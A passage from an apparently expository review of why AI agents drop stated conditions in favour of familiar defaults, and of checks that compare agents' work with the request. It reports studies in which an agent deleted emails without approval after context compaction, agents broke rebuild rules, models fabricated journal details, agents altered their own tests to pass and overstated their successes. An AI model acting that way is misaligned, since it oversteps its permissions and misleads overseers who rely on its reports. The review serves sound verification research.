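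After the repairs, the share of designs that met the limits rose from 56.8% to 98.6% on 44 design tasks. None of the trusses or frames passed at first, but all the trusses and 93.3% of the frames passed afterward. The remaining frames had an unsuitable layout, which the model couldn't fix because it could change only the sizes of the parts. The system reported these designs as failures.

The checker caught excessive deflection, excessive stress and overly slender parts, but it didn't test for a wrong clause or edition. The system's reference library holds only two Chinese standards, and the researchers leave managing different versions to future work.

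A checker with the wrong limits would be just as consistent. This checker allows a simply supported beam to deflect by 1/250 of its span. The beam described earlier narrowly fails a limit of 1/360 but easily passes the 1/250 limit. If an agent loads the wrong limit, the checker will approve the beam, and repeated repairs will only make other designs comply with the wrong rule.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers more codes. Its benchmark has 3,577 building cases under six families of codes, including the Chinese, European, US and Japanese ones, and links every limit to a numbered clause. When the researchers replaced the physics-based checker with a language model, 58.43% of the designs the model accepted broke the requirements. This strongly supports calculating compliance instead of asking a model to judge it. But each building's location fixes the code family in advance,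 so the result doesn't show how often an agent would choose the wrong one.

### Documented errors in tax rules

The clearest documented errors involving a value from the wrong year come from tax. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in a US form for a health insurance credit and used a federal poverty level of $15,060 instead of $14,580. Both figures are official, but $15,060 is the level for 2024, and the form for the 2024 tax year uses the 2023 level. Checking the model's figure against the official 2024 level would therefore not have revealed the error. The model calculated the taxpayer's income as 187% of the poverty level instead of 193%, which caused further errors down the form.

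A second example is less clearly a case of the wrong version. *L-MARS* (2025) asked a model for the 2025 US standard deduction, as amended by a named act. Without search, the model answered $15,350 instead of the correct $15,750. When it reasoned step by step, it took the 2024 deduction and added an estimate for inflation. It ignored the specified amendment, but its answer was a guess and not the pre-amendment figure of $15,000.

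Both of these errors occurred in tests. As an example from ordinary use, Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report by the magazine CanadianSME that accountants had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. It is unclear how many of those taxpayers had told the AI where they lived.

The public evidence for engineering is thinner. None of the building studies described here documents a permit or calculation that used the wrong edition or national annex, but none set out to count such errors, so this is little evidence of how common they are. Emission factors, which convert an activity such as driving into an amount of pollution, also vary by place and standard. *Emission-GPT* (2025), a tool for looking them up, asks the user for the region, emission standard, vehicle type and fuel before it searches its database. This prevents the tool from using a default region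 without the user knowing, though the user still has to check that the factor it returns is for the region they gave.

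## Experiments on why familiar assumptions override stated ones

The cases so far rarely show why an agent dropped a stated condition. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one feature of a task and see whether the errors change too.

At least five explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same error.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pull of frequent training examples | Errors match the familiar version of the task, and become rarer when the task no longer looks familiar |
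| Distrust of odd input | The model treats the condition as a mistake, and does better when told that it is intended |
| Too many conditions at once | Errors rise with the number of conditions, even if none is unusual |
| Forgetting over long tasks | The model follows the condition early on and drops it later |
| Pressure to deliver a result | Changes occur where the condition makes the task fail, and become rarer when the model may report failure |

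### Known problems with one condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested models on ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems for which the habitual solution gives the wrong answer. To create the 84 maths problems, a language model suggested five changes to each of 220 competition and benchmark questions. A second model and a human expert then kept only the changes that left the problem solvable but gave it a different answer. The other 80 problems are variations on ten kinds of logic puzzle.

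One of the puzzles is based on Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which every adult pair produces a new pair each month. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) interpreted the pair as "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence.

A model can get such a puzzle wrong because it misread the condition or because it understood the condition and then ignored it. To separate the two, another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judged whether they reflected the stated conditions. The main score counts only the attempts that passed this test:

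score = correct attempts that reflected the conditions / all attempts that reflected the conditions

If 12 of 16 attempts reflect the conditions and 6 of those 12 reach the right answer, the score is 50%. The test is only a rough measure of understanding, since a model can restate a condition without inferring what follows from it.

Jang and colleagues found three patterns of override:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model keeps reinterpreting a plain statement and drifts between readings.
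- **Input distrust.** The model assumes a typing or translation error. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention.** The model uses only some of the instructions, typically the last or most noticeable ones.

The table compares models without and with extended reasoning. AIME is a US school mathematics competition.

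| Models | Altered AIME items | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 59% → 49% | 41% → 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 45% → 33% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off and on | 46% → 24% | 74% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 59% → 50% | 70% → 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 58% → 57% | 80% → 66% |

The first row, in which QwQ-32B scores below the non-reasoning model it is paired with, is weaker evidence than it looks. On the AIME items, the two margins of error, about 7 or 8 points each, overlap. Counting all attempts narrows the gap to 42% against 46%, and QwQ-32B scores higher on the puzzles. The Qwen3 results are more convincing because the differences are larger and the only change was whether reasoning was on. For Gemini and Claude, reasoning made little difference on one of the two sets.

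These models date from 2024 and 2025. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used a similar method on nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

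The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Models did better on riddles they could recite more closely, but worse on the altered versions of those riddles.

The problem persisted in models from early 2026, although Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly. All nine models ran with reasoning off, so the study can't show whether newer reasoning models are as prone to it as Qwen3 was. The particle physics test described earlier is more encouraging, since the stronger models replaced the stated formulas with familiar ones in only about 1% of their answers.

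### Where reasoning helps and where it hurts

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) found that reasoning made models much more likely to respect an explicit condition. Niimi asked models for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The journal requirement is awkward because the best-known computer science papers usually appear at conferences. Each model produced 250 references with reasoning and 250 with little or none.

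| Fault | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
| Invented paper | about 8% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly listed real conference papers and described them accurately. With reasoning, they more often changed the facts to fit the request. For example, one model attributed Autoformer, a NeurIPS paper on forecasting, to an IEEE journal and made up the volume and page numbers.

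Niimi describes this as trading honest violations for distortions that are harder to detect. That is true of some references, but the share with none of the three faults also rose, from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. Most of the improvement therefore seems real.

This doesn't conflict with ReasoningTrap, because the two conditions affect the task differently. "Journal articles only" restricts which answers are acceptable, so a model can use its reasoning to list candidates and discard the ones that fail. Specifying that a rabbit is infertile changes the problem itself, and a long solution gives the model more chances to return to the usual problem. Jang and colleagues saw signs of this in reasoning models' wrong solutions, where later paragraphs increasingly resembled the solution to the original problem.

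The models also differ, and GPT-5.2 is much newer than Qwen3. A third benchmark, *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), helps here because it includes Qwen3 models. Its 1,012 questions give instructions that go against habits models learn in training, such as writing code without comments or giving advice without a list. On the English questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% and the non-reasoning version 40%.

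One of the eight question types reverses that result. It includes multiple-choice questions with no correct option, which the model should point out. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, for a total of 1,520 in 20 days, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 6% on this question type, and the non-reasoning version scored 35%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 19%, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning doesn't always cause this failure, since OpenAI's o3, also a reasoning model, scored 57%.

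Engineering requests contain both kinds of condition. Some, such as "use only blockMesh", restrict the solution, and an agent can check its finished files against them. Others change the problem, such as a simple support in place of a fixed one. An agent that overlooks this change could reason for a long time about the wrong beam.

### The pull of familiar meanings

The clearest evidence that familiarity causes errors comes from tests with altered arithmetic. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of simple sums, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication. In one test, the models had to work out the new meanings from examples. In a control, letters replaced the operators, as in "5 A 4".

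| Qwen2.5 72B | Familiar symbols, new meanings | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 29% | 96% |
| 512 examples | 45% | 99.6% |

The model had to learn a new mapping in both cases, but with familiar symbols it also had to set aside the old one. A non-standard normalisation in physics can cause the same difficulty, because it gives a familiar symbol such as C_F an unfamiliar value.

Stating the rule helps a great deal. GPT-5 answered 83.7% of questions correctly with the rule stated and no examples, averaged over nine kinds of altered rule. Ignoring the rule would have scored about 20%, because the standard answer sometimes happens to be right. Some remaining errors have causes other than a return to standard arithmetic. Qwen2.5 72B was right only 44% of the time when it had to give results in another number base, even with the base stated, which O'Brien and colleagues attribute to the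 difficulty of the conversion itself.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested everyday conditions. Their standard example is a car wash 50 metres away: should you walk or drive? Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rates were:

- 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro;
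- 8.8% for GPT-5.2;
- 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6;
- 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a model of competing associations. In simplified form:

odds of the shortcut answer = (how much more common the shortcut is in training) × (how strongly the prompt favours it)

If the link between short distances and walking is 20 times as common as the link between car washes and cars, the rest of the prompt has to favour driving by more than 20 to 1. This is a useful way to picture the problem, but it isn't proof, because the paper's main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the result. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they couldn't measure how common either association was.

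One of Hu and colleagues' own results counts against a simple version of the theory. In 2,925 further questions, a model had to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if frequency alone mattered. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, such as the link between a scientist and a particular award, matter more than overall fame. That would fit engineering defaults, which are also specific, but nobody can test it directly without the training data.

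### Distrust of odd requests

In the Tower of Hanoi example, the model took an unusual condition for a mistake. This does not seem to be the main cause of such errors, because telling a model that the problem is correct fixes only some of them. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as given. Three versions of this hint raised its score on the altered AIME items from 33% to between 38% and 45%, which left most of the gap between that score and the 75% it achieved on the original problems.

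Cutting off the model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens helped more, raising the score to 54%, but it is a poor remedy because it also lowered the score on the original problems to 31%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models dismiss altered arithmetic as noise. They gave Qwen2.5 14B either examples that all followed the same altered rule or examples that each followed a different one. With 64 examples, the model fell back on standard arithmetic in 14.5% of cases when the rule was consistent and in 44.5% when the rules varied. It therefore did not dismiss a consistent altered rule as noise, even if it often failed to work the rule out.

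Distrust is also a poor explanation for the eye study result, because the agent included the injection count even though its instructions gave a reason for leaving it out.

### Many conditions at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that met between 1 and 12 conditions, such as a word count, a banned letter or a fixed number of paragraphs. Fixed code checked every condition. The average chance of meeting any one condition fell steadily with the number of conditions, k:

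chance = 72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight conditions this gives about 41%. The models met all eight at once only 5.7% of the time.

Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each condition should multiply. But a model that independently met each of eight conditions 41% of the time would meet all eight only 0.08% of the time. The observed rate of 5.7% is much higher, probably because the average combines strong and weak models and easy and hard conditions. A single curve for all models therefore describes individual models poorly.

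The differences between model generations are large:

| Model | Requests with every condition met | Number of conditions at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 32% | 3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 50% | 6 |

Even GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven conditions, and a simulation request can easily contain more. But an engineering condition such as an inlet velocity is a single number to copy into a file, while a word count requires the model to keep track as it writes. Vasileva found that as conditions were added, compliance fell most for those that require keeping track and hardly at all for simple yes-or-no choices.

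Overload explains why models miss conditions better than it explains which conditions they use instead. A model that writes 63 words when asked for 60, for example, has missed a condition without replacing it with a standard one. Overload should also cause models to miss different conditions in different runs, but the agent in the eye study made the same change in every finished run, which looks more like a consistent preference.

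### Conditions lost during long tasks

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent software usually has the model summarise the work so far, then discards the full record and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. If the summary omits a condition, the agent may not see that condition again.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original program. On average, the first summary of an agent's context omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted nearly two, although the summary instructions asked for constraints to be kept. The average number of rules omitted per summary was 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8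 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Summaries lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. Salle and colleagues compared 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions with the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover instructions about what to build from its own files, but that the files contain no record of prohibitions. In a simulation, an inlet velocity already written to the input file would probably survive, but an instruction to use a certain sign convention in later derivations might not.

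*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do after such a loss. An agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the condition (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). The missing condition therefore accounts for most of the deletions. But when the user repeated the condition right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Some summaries had changed the task to deleting emails, and the agent may have followed that description.

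This experiment also shows how forgetting a condition can lead an agent to use a default. Once the condition is gone, the agent treats the matter as unspecified and does what is usual for the task.

Models can stop following conditions even without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared a ban on bullet points with a requirement to begin each reply with a status line. As conversations grew longer, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B increasingly broke the ban but kept adding the status line. Gemma 4 31B followed both throughout. This difference between bans and requirements may also explain the error in the eye study.

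A model may also recall a condition but not apply it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats recalling a condition and applying it as separate abilities, which fits Schwartz's observation that Claude reverted to textbook conventions even after writing down the unusual ones.

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem stronger models will solve. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) argues that a stronger model can still make this error as long as the condition appears only near the start of a growing conversation. Salle and colleagues found differences between models that suggest the choice of model matters a great deal, though no model they tested followed every rule.

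Forgetting can't explain errors in short tasks, such as when Song and colleagues had models write simulation files in a single call. It may not be the cause in long tasks either. When agents cheated in the program-rebuilding test, they began before the first compaction.

### Pressure to deliver a result

Niimi's request required the models to supply ten articles, fill in every field and add no explanation. A model that knew only conference papers had no permitted way to say so, and could either break the condition or alter the facts. Niimi recommends giving models an explicit way to report that they can't meet a condition, but didn't test whether this reduces distortion.

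Some of the replication cases, such as the PEGASUS run with the failed download, fit this explanation, but the extra variable in the eye study does not, because it saved the agent no work. A direct test would give agents the same impossible request with and without permission to report failure. None of these experiments included that comparison, so the evidence for pressure is mostly circumstantial.

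### From puzzles to engineering agents

The controlled tests show that a model can follow a familiar pattern instead of a condition it has just read. Their error rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in engineering practice, because researchers wrote or selected the questions to provoke the failure. Most engineering requests are closer to the standard case, where the familiar pattern gives the right answer.

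Unlike a model that answers a puzzle, an agent can reread the request, inspect its files and revise its work. That should help with conditions that resemble a filter, but perhaps not with a changed boundary condition, because ignoring it causes no error message. Agents also face long tasks and compaction, which the puzzles leave out.

*When Words Change the Model* (Pellegrino and Mauro, 2025) reports the experiment closest to engineering. GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had to turn descriptions of 11 known scheduling and placement problems into code for a solver. Claude 4 set up all 11 original problems correctly. When the researchers moved the problems to a new setting, such as from cars to knapsacks, the best models set up 8 correctly. When the researchers also added misleading wording, the best result fell to 5.

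Not all of these errors are overrides. In one case, the researchers disguised a Sudoku as a task about placing queens on a board and added a request to "maximise" the variety of pieces. They marked models wrong for treating it as a maximisation problem, even though those models had followed the request literally. Misleading wording rarely caused errors when the description included an explicit mathematical formulation. Engineers may therefore avoid some errors by writing a boundary condition as an equation as well as in words, although the study covers few problems and the models it tested are now old.

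Most of the experiments also measure only whether a model departs from a condition and not whether it tells the user, though a substitution is silent only if the user isn't told. The false journal references in Niimi's study come closest to showing this, since they hide the departure.

A better test for engineering would use tasks like the beam with the wrong supports. Researchers could give an agent an example file with fixed ends, then ask for simple supports in half of the runs and fixed ends in the other half. They could vary the length of the task and the number of other conditions, and compare the request with the input file the agent writes and with its report.

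## Checks that compare the work with the request

Comparing the request with the input file and the agent's report is as useful in everyday work as in an experiment. Some scientists already want such a comparison. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about what they would need before they trusted an agent with their own studies. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), several check AI answers against the original publications instead of accepting a summary. Researchers may also need to know whether the agent followed the requested method, which sources it left out and what information it accessed.

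The article doesn't report how many of the 17 raised the question of method. Ai2 recruited all 17 through its own earlier surveys, so they may not be typical. Ai2 proposes tests that compare an agent's methods as well as its results with an established human workflow, but it has not developed them yet.

Simulation specialists tend to look at the result. For *Catching Your AI's Hallucination*, Wong (2026) asked staff at two companies that sell simulation software or services how to recognise an AI error. They suggested checking whether the result violates physics, comparing it with standard benchmarks, and being suspicious when two similar inputs give very different answers. The beam with fixed ends would pass all three tests because its forces balance, the result matches the handbook solution for a fixed beam, and a slightly longer beam deflects slightly more.

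One of the specialists, Santosh Kini of Keysight, also recommends confirming AI predictions with a conventional solver. That helps when an AI has estimated a result without solving the equations. But if an agent has written the wrong supports into the input file, the solver will only confirm the result for the wrong beam.

### Independent checks in engineering and clinical trials

Engineers and statisticians had ways of checking each other's work long before AI agents, and these differ in what they compare.

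| Practice | What it checks | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Independent design check of a structure | The designer's drawings and sizes | A second engineer's calculation from the design brief |
| Double programming in a clinical trial | The first programmer's datasets and tables | A second programmer's, written from the same analysis plan |
| Benchmark problems, such as those of the simulation association NAFEMS | A program's answer to a standard problem | A published target value |
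| Validation as ASME defines it | A model's predictions | Measurements of the real system |

The design check and double programming can catch a silent substitution, because the second person goes back to the brief or the plan. In the strictest design checks, the checker works for another organisation and doesn't see the designer's calculations. An engineer who calculated the example beam from the brief would get a deflection of 16.9 mm and reject the agent's 3.4 mm. A benchmark problem tests whether the software can solve a standard case, so it can't reveal a wrong support condition in a particular job.

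The eye study described earlier suggests how double programming would work on an agent, because the researchers already had an analysis of the same data. Comparing the hazard ratio for starting vision would have revealed the forbidden injection count in only four of the eight finished runs, while comparing the lists of variables would have revealed it in all eight.

Double programming, like AI review, can miss errors when the plan is ambiguous. Two people may interpret the plan in the same way and agree on a result that the client didn't want.

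### Listing the conditions and reading them back

A comparison with the request needs a list of what the request says. The user should write or approve it before the agent starts, so that the agent's own result can't influence it. For the beam it could look like this:

| Condition | Requested value | Where to read it back |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 6 m | Coordinates of the two ends |
| Load | 10 kN per metre, downwards | Load definition |
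| Supports | Both ends held up and free to rotate | Rotation settings at each end |

A person or a short program should read each value from the input file rather than from the agent's summary, as the carbon storage system does with the injection rate and dates. If the file omits a setting, the checker has to get its value from the run itself.

Even an agent that rarely loses a condition can fail often on a long list. Suppose a task has 30 conditions and the agent keeps each one 98% of the time. If the losses are independent, the chance that all 30 survive is

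0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

so 45% of runs contain at least one wrong condition. To get everything right in 95% of runs, the agent would have to keep each condition about 99.8% of the time. Checking is another way to get there. If reading the values back finds nine out of ten lost conditions and someone corrects them, the loss per condition falls from 2% to 0.2%, and 0.998³⁰ is about 0.94.

The 98% is an assumption, and real losses may come in groups, because an agent that copies a tutorial can lose several conditions at once. The average would still be 0.6 lost conditions per run, but the losses would fall on fewer runs, so more than 55% of runs would have no errors.

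### Changing one value to see what happens

Another check is to change one thing and see whether the result moves as predicted. The user has to choose the change carefully. Doubling the load on the beam doubles its deflection whether the ends are fixed or free to rotate. Doubling the stiffness halves the deflection in both cases, and doubling the span multiplies it by 16. None of these changes would reveal the wrong supports, but two others would:

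- **Ask the agent for fixed ends instead of simple supports.** The midspan moment should drop from 45 to 15 kNm. If the agent used fixed ends both times, nothing changes.
- **Lower one end of the beam by 10 mm in the input file.** A beam on simple supports tilts without any change in its bending moments. Fixed ends resist the tilt, and the moment at each end changes by 6EIδ/L², where δ is the 10 mm. That is 6 × 10,000 × 0.01 / 36 ≈ 16.7 kNm.

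A change of this kind can show that a condition affects the result, but not that its value is right. Suppose the agent in the carbon storage case injected 10 kg/s whatever the request said. A user who asked for 4 kg/s instead of 2 would see the same injected amount and know that something was wrong. If the agent multiplied every requested rate by five, the injected amount would double as expected and the user would miss the error. The wrong inlet velocity in the graphene reactor was probably an error of this second kind, since it seems to have come from using the wrong temperature in a conversion.

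Sometimes the result barely depends on the condition. When Taverniers and colleagues gave the caprock the permeability of the storage layer, the output matched the valid simulation's. A user who changed the caprock's permeability and saw no effect couldn't tell whether the agent had ignored the value or the simulated period was too short for it to matter.

If the request excludes something, the user can remove it. In the eye study, someone could have deleted the injection count from the data and rerun the agent's code. A model that used the count would have crashed, unless the code calculated it from other records.

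### Cases with a known answer

A limit test uses an extreme or simplified case whose answer is already known, such as the graphene reactor with its reaction switched off. It helps only if the requested condition and the likely default give different answers in that case. With no load, for example, both beams have zero deflection, so the test can't distinguish them.

The answer used to check an agent's work has to come from somewhere other than the agent. Chiang and He took their criteria from hand calculations, analytical limits, conservation balances and published rates, because the researcher didn't know enough physics to judge whether a result was plausible. They also refused to count an assistant's explanation as evidence.

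Agreement in one case can be misleading. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for large elastic deformations. It matched the exact solution for a uniform deformation to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ but was wrong for other loads and meshes. It also failed a very simple test. When every point on the boundary moved by the same amount, the point inside should have moved with them but didn't. The cause was a wrong derivative in the code.

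Known solutions can also test the simulator rather than the setup. Taverniers and colleagues compared GEOS with the exact solution for a water-filled porous column that slowly compresses under a load. With a finer grid and shorter time steps, the largest error in displacement fell from 3.3% to 1.1%. This is evidence that the solver works in that case, but no agent took part, so it doesn't show whether an agent's input files are right.

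### Repeated runs and logs of assumptions

Running the same request several times can expose an agent's unstated choices. Yuan and Ramanathan had the same agent read 100 dark matter papers twice and could compare the two results for 92 of them. The accuracy hardly changed for most papers, but for seven it changed by at least 0.1 orders of magnitude, or about 26%. For the two papers with the largest changes, the agent had chosen a different physical scenario or a different rescaling.

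Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest something similar for laboratories, where an agent could write several candidate protocols and software could analyse how they vary. Comparing the protocols won't reveal a substitution that the agent makes every time, as it did with the injection count.

A log of assumptions should reveal choices more directly. In the carbon storage system, fixed code records each default it supplies, with the component, field, value and reason. But the log omits values that the language model wrote, because the input file doesn't show whether the model took a number from the request or inferred it. The system can also apply a default before the user has approved it. A log also won't help if the agent overrides a condition without realising it.

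### Putting the study in a contract

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a *study contract*, a record that a person approves before the agent starts and that the agent can't change afterwards. It fixes:

- the question, and how broad a claim the study may support;
- the data;
- the methods or groups to compare;
- the measures and the rules for deciding the outcome;
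- every run that should take place;
- the evidence that each claim needs;
- who approved the study;
- which changes the agent may make on its own.

When someone approves the contract, software calculates a digest, a short code that changes if anything in the contract changes. Later records refer to that digest, so a program can check whether a run belongs to the approved contract. If the contract lists 24 runs and four crash, the program will find four runs unaccounted for, even though a report that averages the other 20 may look complete.

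An agent can still adapt under a contract that has rules about permitted changes. The contract has to state what the agent may change, because software can't tell this from the name of a setting. Training with smaller batches, for example, may be harmless in one study and alter the outcome in another. An agent that needs to make a change the contract doesn't permit must get a new approval or label the work as exploratory. Under such a contract, the agent that couldn't download the pretrained PEGASUS model could still have trained one from scratch, but not as a test of the original claim.

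Waks and Glocker also explain why a reviewer who sees only the finished work can't always judge it. If a study lacks a certain results file, the reviewer can't tell whether that is a fault without knowing whether the contract required the file. The same is true of the beam, because a model with fixed ends is right for one client and wrong for another.

A small test used eight study packages, each in a clean version and a version with one planted fault. A fixed program that had the contract found all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the packages without the contract, although some packages still contained details of the approval.

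| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Approved and executed versions don't match | 18 |
| Compared methods get unequal training conditions | 17 |
| Claim goes beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are incomplete | 17 |
| Workload differs from the approved one | 16 |
| Results file doesn't match its recorded digest | 16 |
| Division of the data isn't stated | 2 |
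| Required results file is missing | 1 |

The models were good at spotting contradictions within a package but poor at noticing omissions. They didn't approve any of the faulty packages. When they didn't flag a fault, they either abstained, as they were told to do if they lacked information, or failed to return a usable answer. But they abstained in 63 of the 144 judgments of clean packages, so a person would have had to review many sound studies.

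The test favours the fixed program because it had the contract and applied a rule chosen for the fault being tested. Waks and Glocker wrote all the packages themselves and haven't yet compared reviewers that have the same information.

Checking work against a contract also can't catch a mistake made in drafting the contract. If a model turns "simple supports" into fixed ends in the contract and the user approves it, every later check against the contract will pass a beam with fixed ends.

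### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents often test their own code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues studied how well this works on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. They had 15 models write programs and, separately, tests. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones.

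| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

The model that wrote the best programs was therefore far from the best at testing them.

Six models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code. The researchers examined 249 submitted programs that failed an independent evaluation and looked for weaknesses in the agents' own checks. One submission could have several weaknesses.

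| Weakness | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
| Tests covered only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| Test and program shared an error or unchecked assumption | 28.5% |
| Agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the program after the last test | 6.0% |
| Test was too lenient to detect a real error | 4.4% |

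Of these, a shared error is the closest to silent substitution. In one task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation in both the program and the expected results. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. An agent that assumes fixed ends could likewise write a test with an expected midspan moment of 15 kNm.

The study covers only programs that were still wrong at the end. It leaves out errors that the agents found and fixed, so it doesn't measure how often self-testing works. Three language models assigned the categories. They gave identical labels in 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model settled the rest.

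Agents can also overestimate or underestimate their own success. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four agents made a total of 400 attempts to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. They claimed success in 128 attempts, but an auditor found only 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor found 27.

Questioning the agent doesn't reliably help either. Chiang and He tested four combinations of assistant and instructions, and in three of them the assistant confidently defended wrong results.

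### Review by a separate agent

Hamdi and colleagues also tried having a second agent do the testing. The coder and the tester both received the specification, but the tester could only run the program and couldn't read the coder's source code or conversation. It wrote tests from the specification, kept them for later versions, and decided when to submit the program. This resembles a design check in which the checker doesn't see the designer's calculations.

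When GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, 79 of 85 submissions (93%) were correct. When the models swapped roles, 75 (88%) were correct. Both results are better than either model achieved when it wrote each program in one attempt without running it. But the researchers didn't test either model as a single agent that could run and revise its code, so part of the gain may come from revision rather than from the separate tester. The testers approved 16 incorrect programs.

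How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20% of substituted conditions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they share the default that caused the error, they may miss exactly the same cases, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general,

share that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16r,

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 12%.

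AI reviewers seem to share blind spots. Schwartz found terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested agents that audit research claims, and all three auditors missed that a report had removed a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. If three auditors each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error only 0.8% of the time, but a single example can't establish how often shared misses happen.

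Adding models won't help if they all lack the same information. In the test by Waks and Glocker, 17 of the 18 models failed to flag the missing results file. Giving one reviewer the list of required files would probably have helped more than adding a nineteenth model. Two reviewers are also more likely to make different mistakes if they do different work. One could read the values in the input file while the other calculates the expected result from the request alone.

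The instructions given to a reviewing agent also matter. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that reviewers should use agents to try to break a claim. Agents have made new analyses very easy to produce, so it is now easy to attempt to refute them too.

To show how easily an agent can support a requested conclusion, researchers gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, while the second found almost no difference.

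The two agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. The second agent's margin of error runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Still, a reader who saw only one report wouldn't know how much depended on choices nobody had specified.

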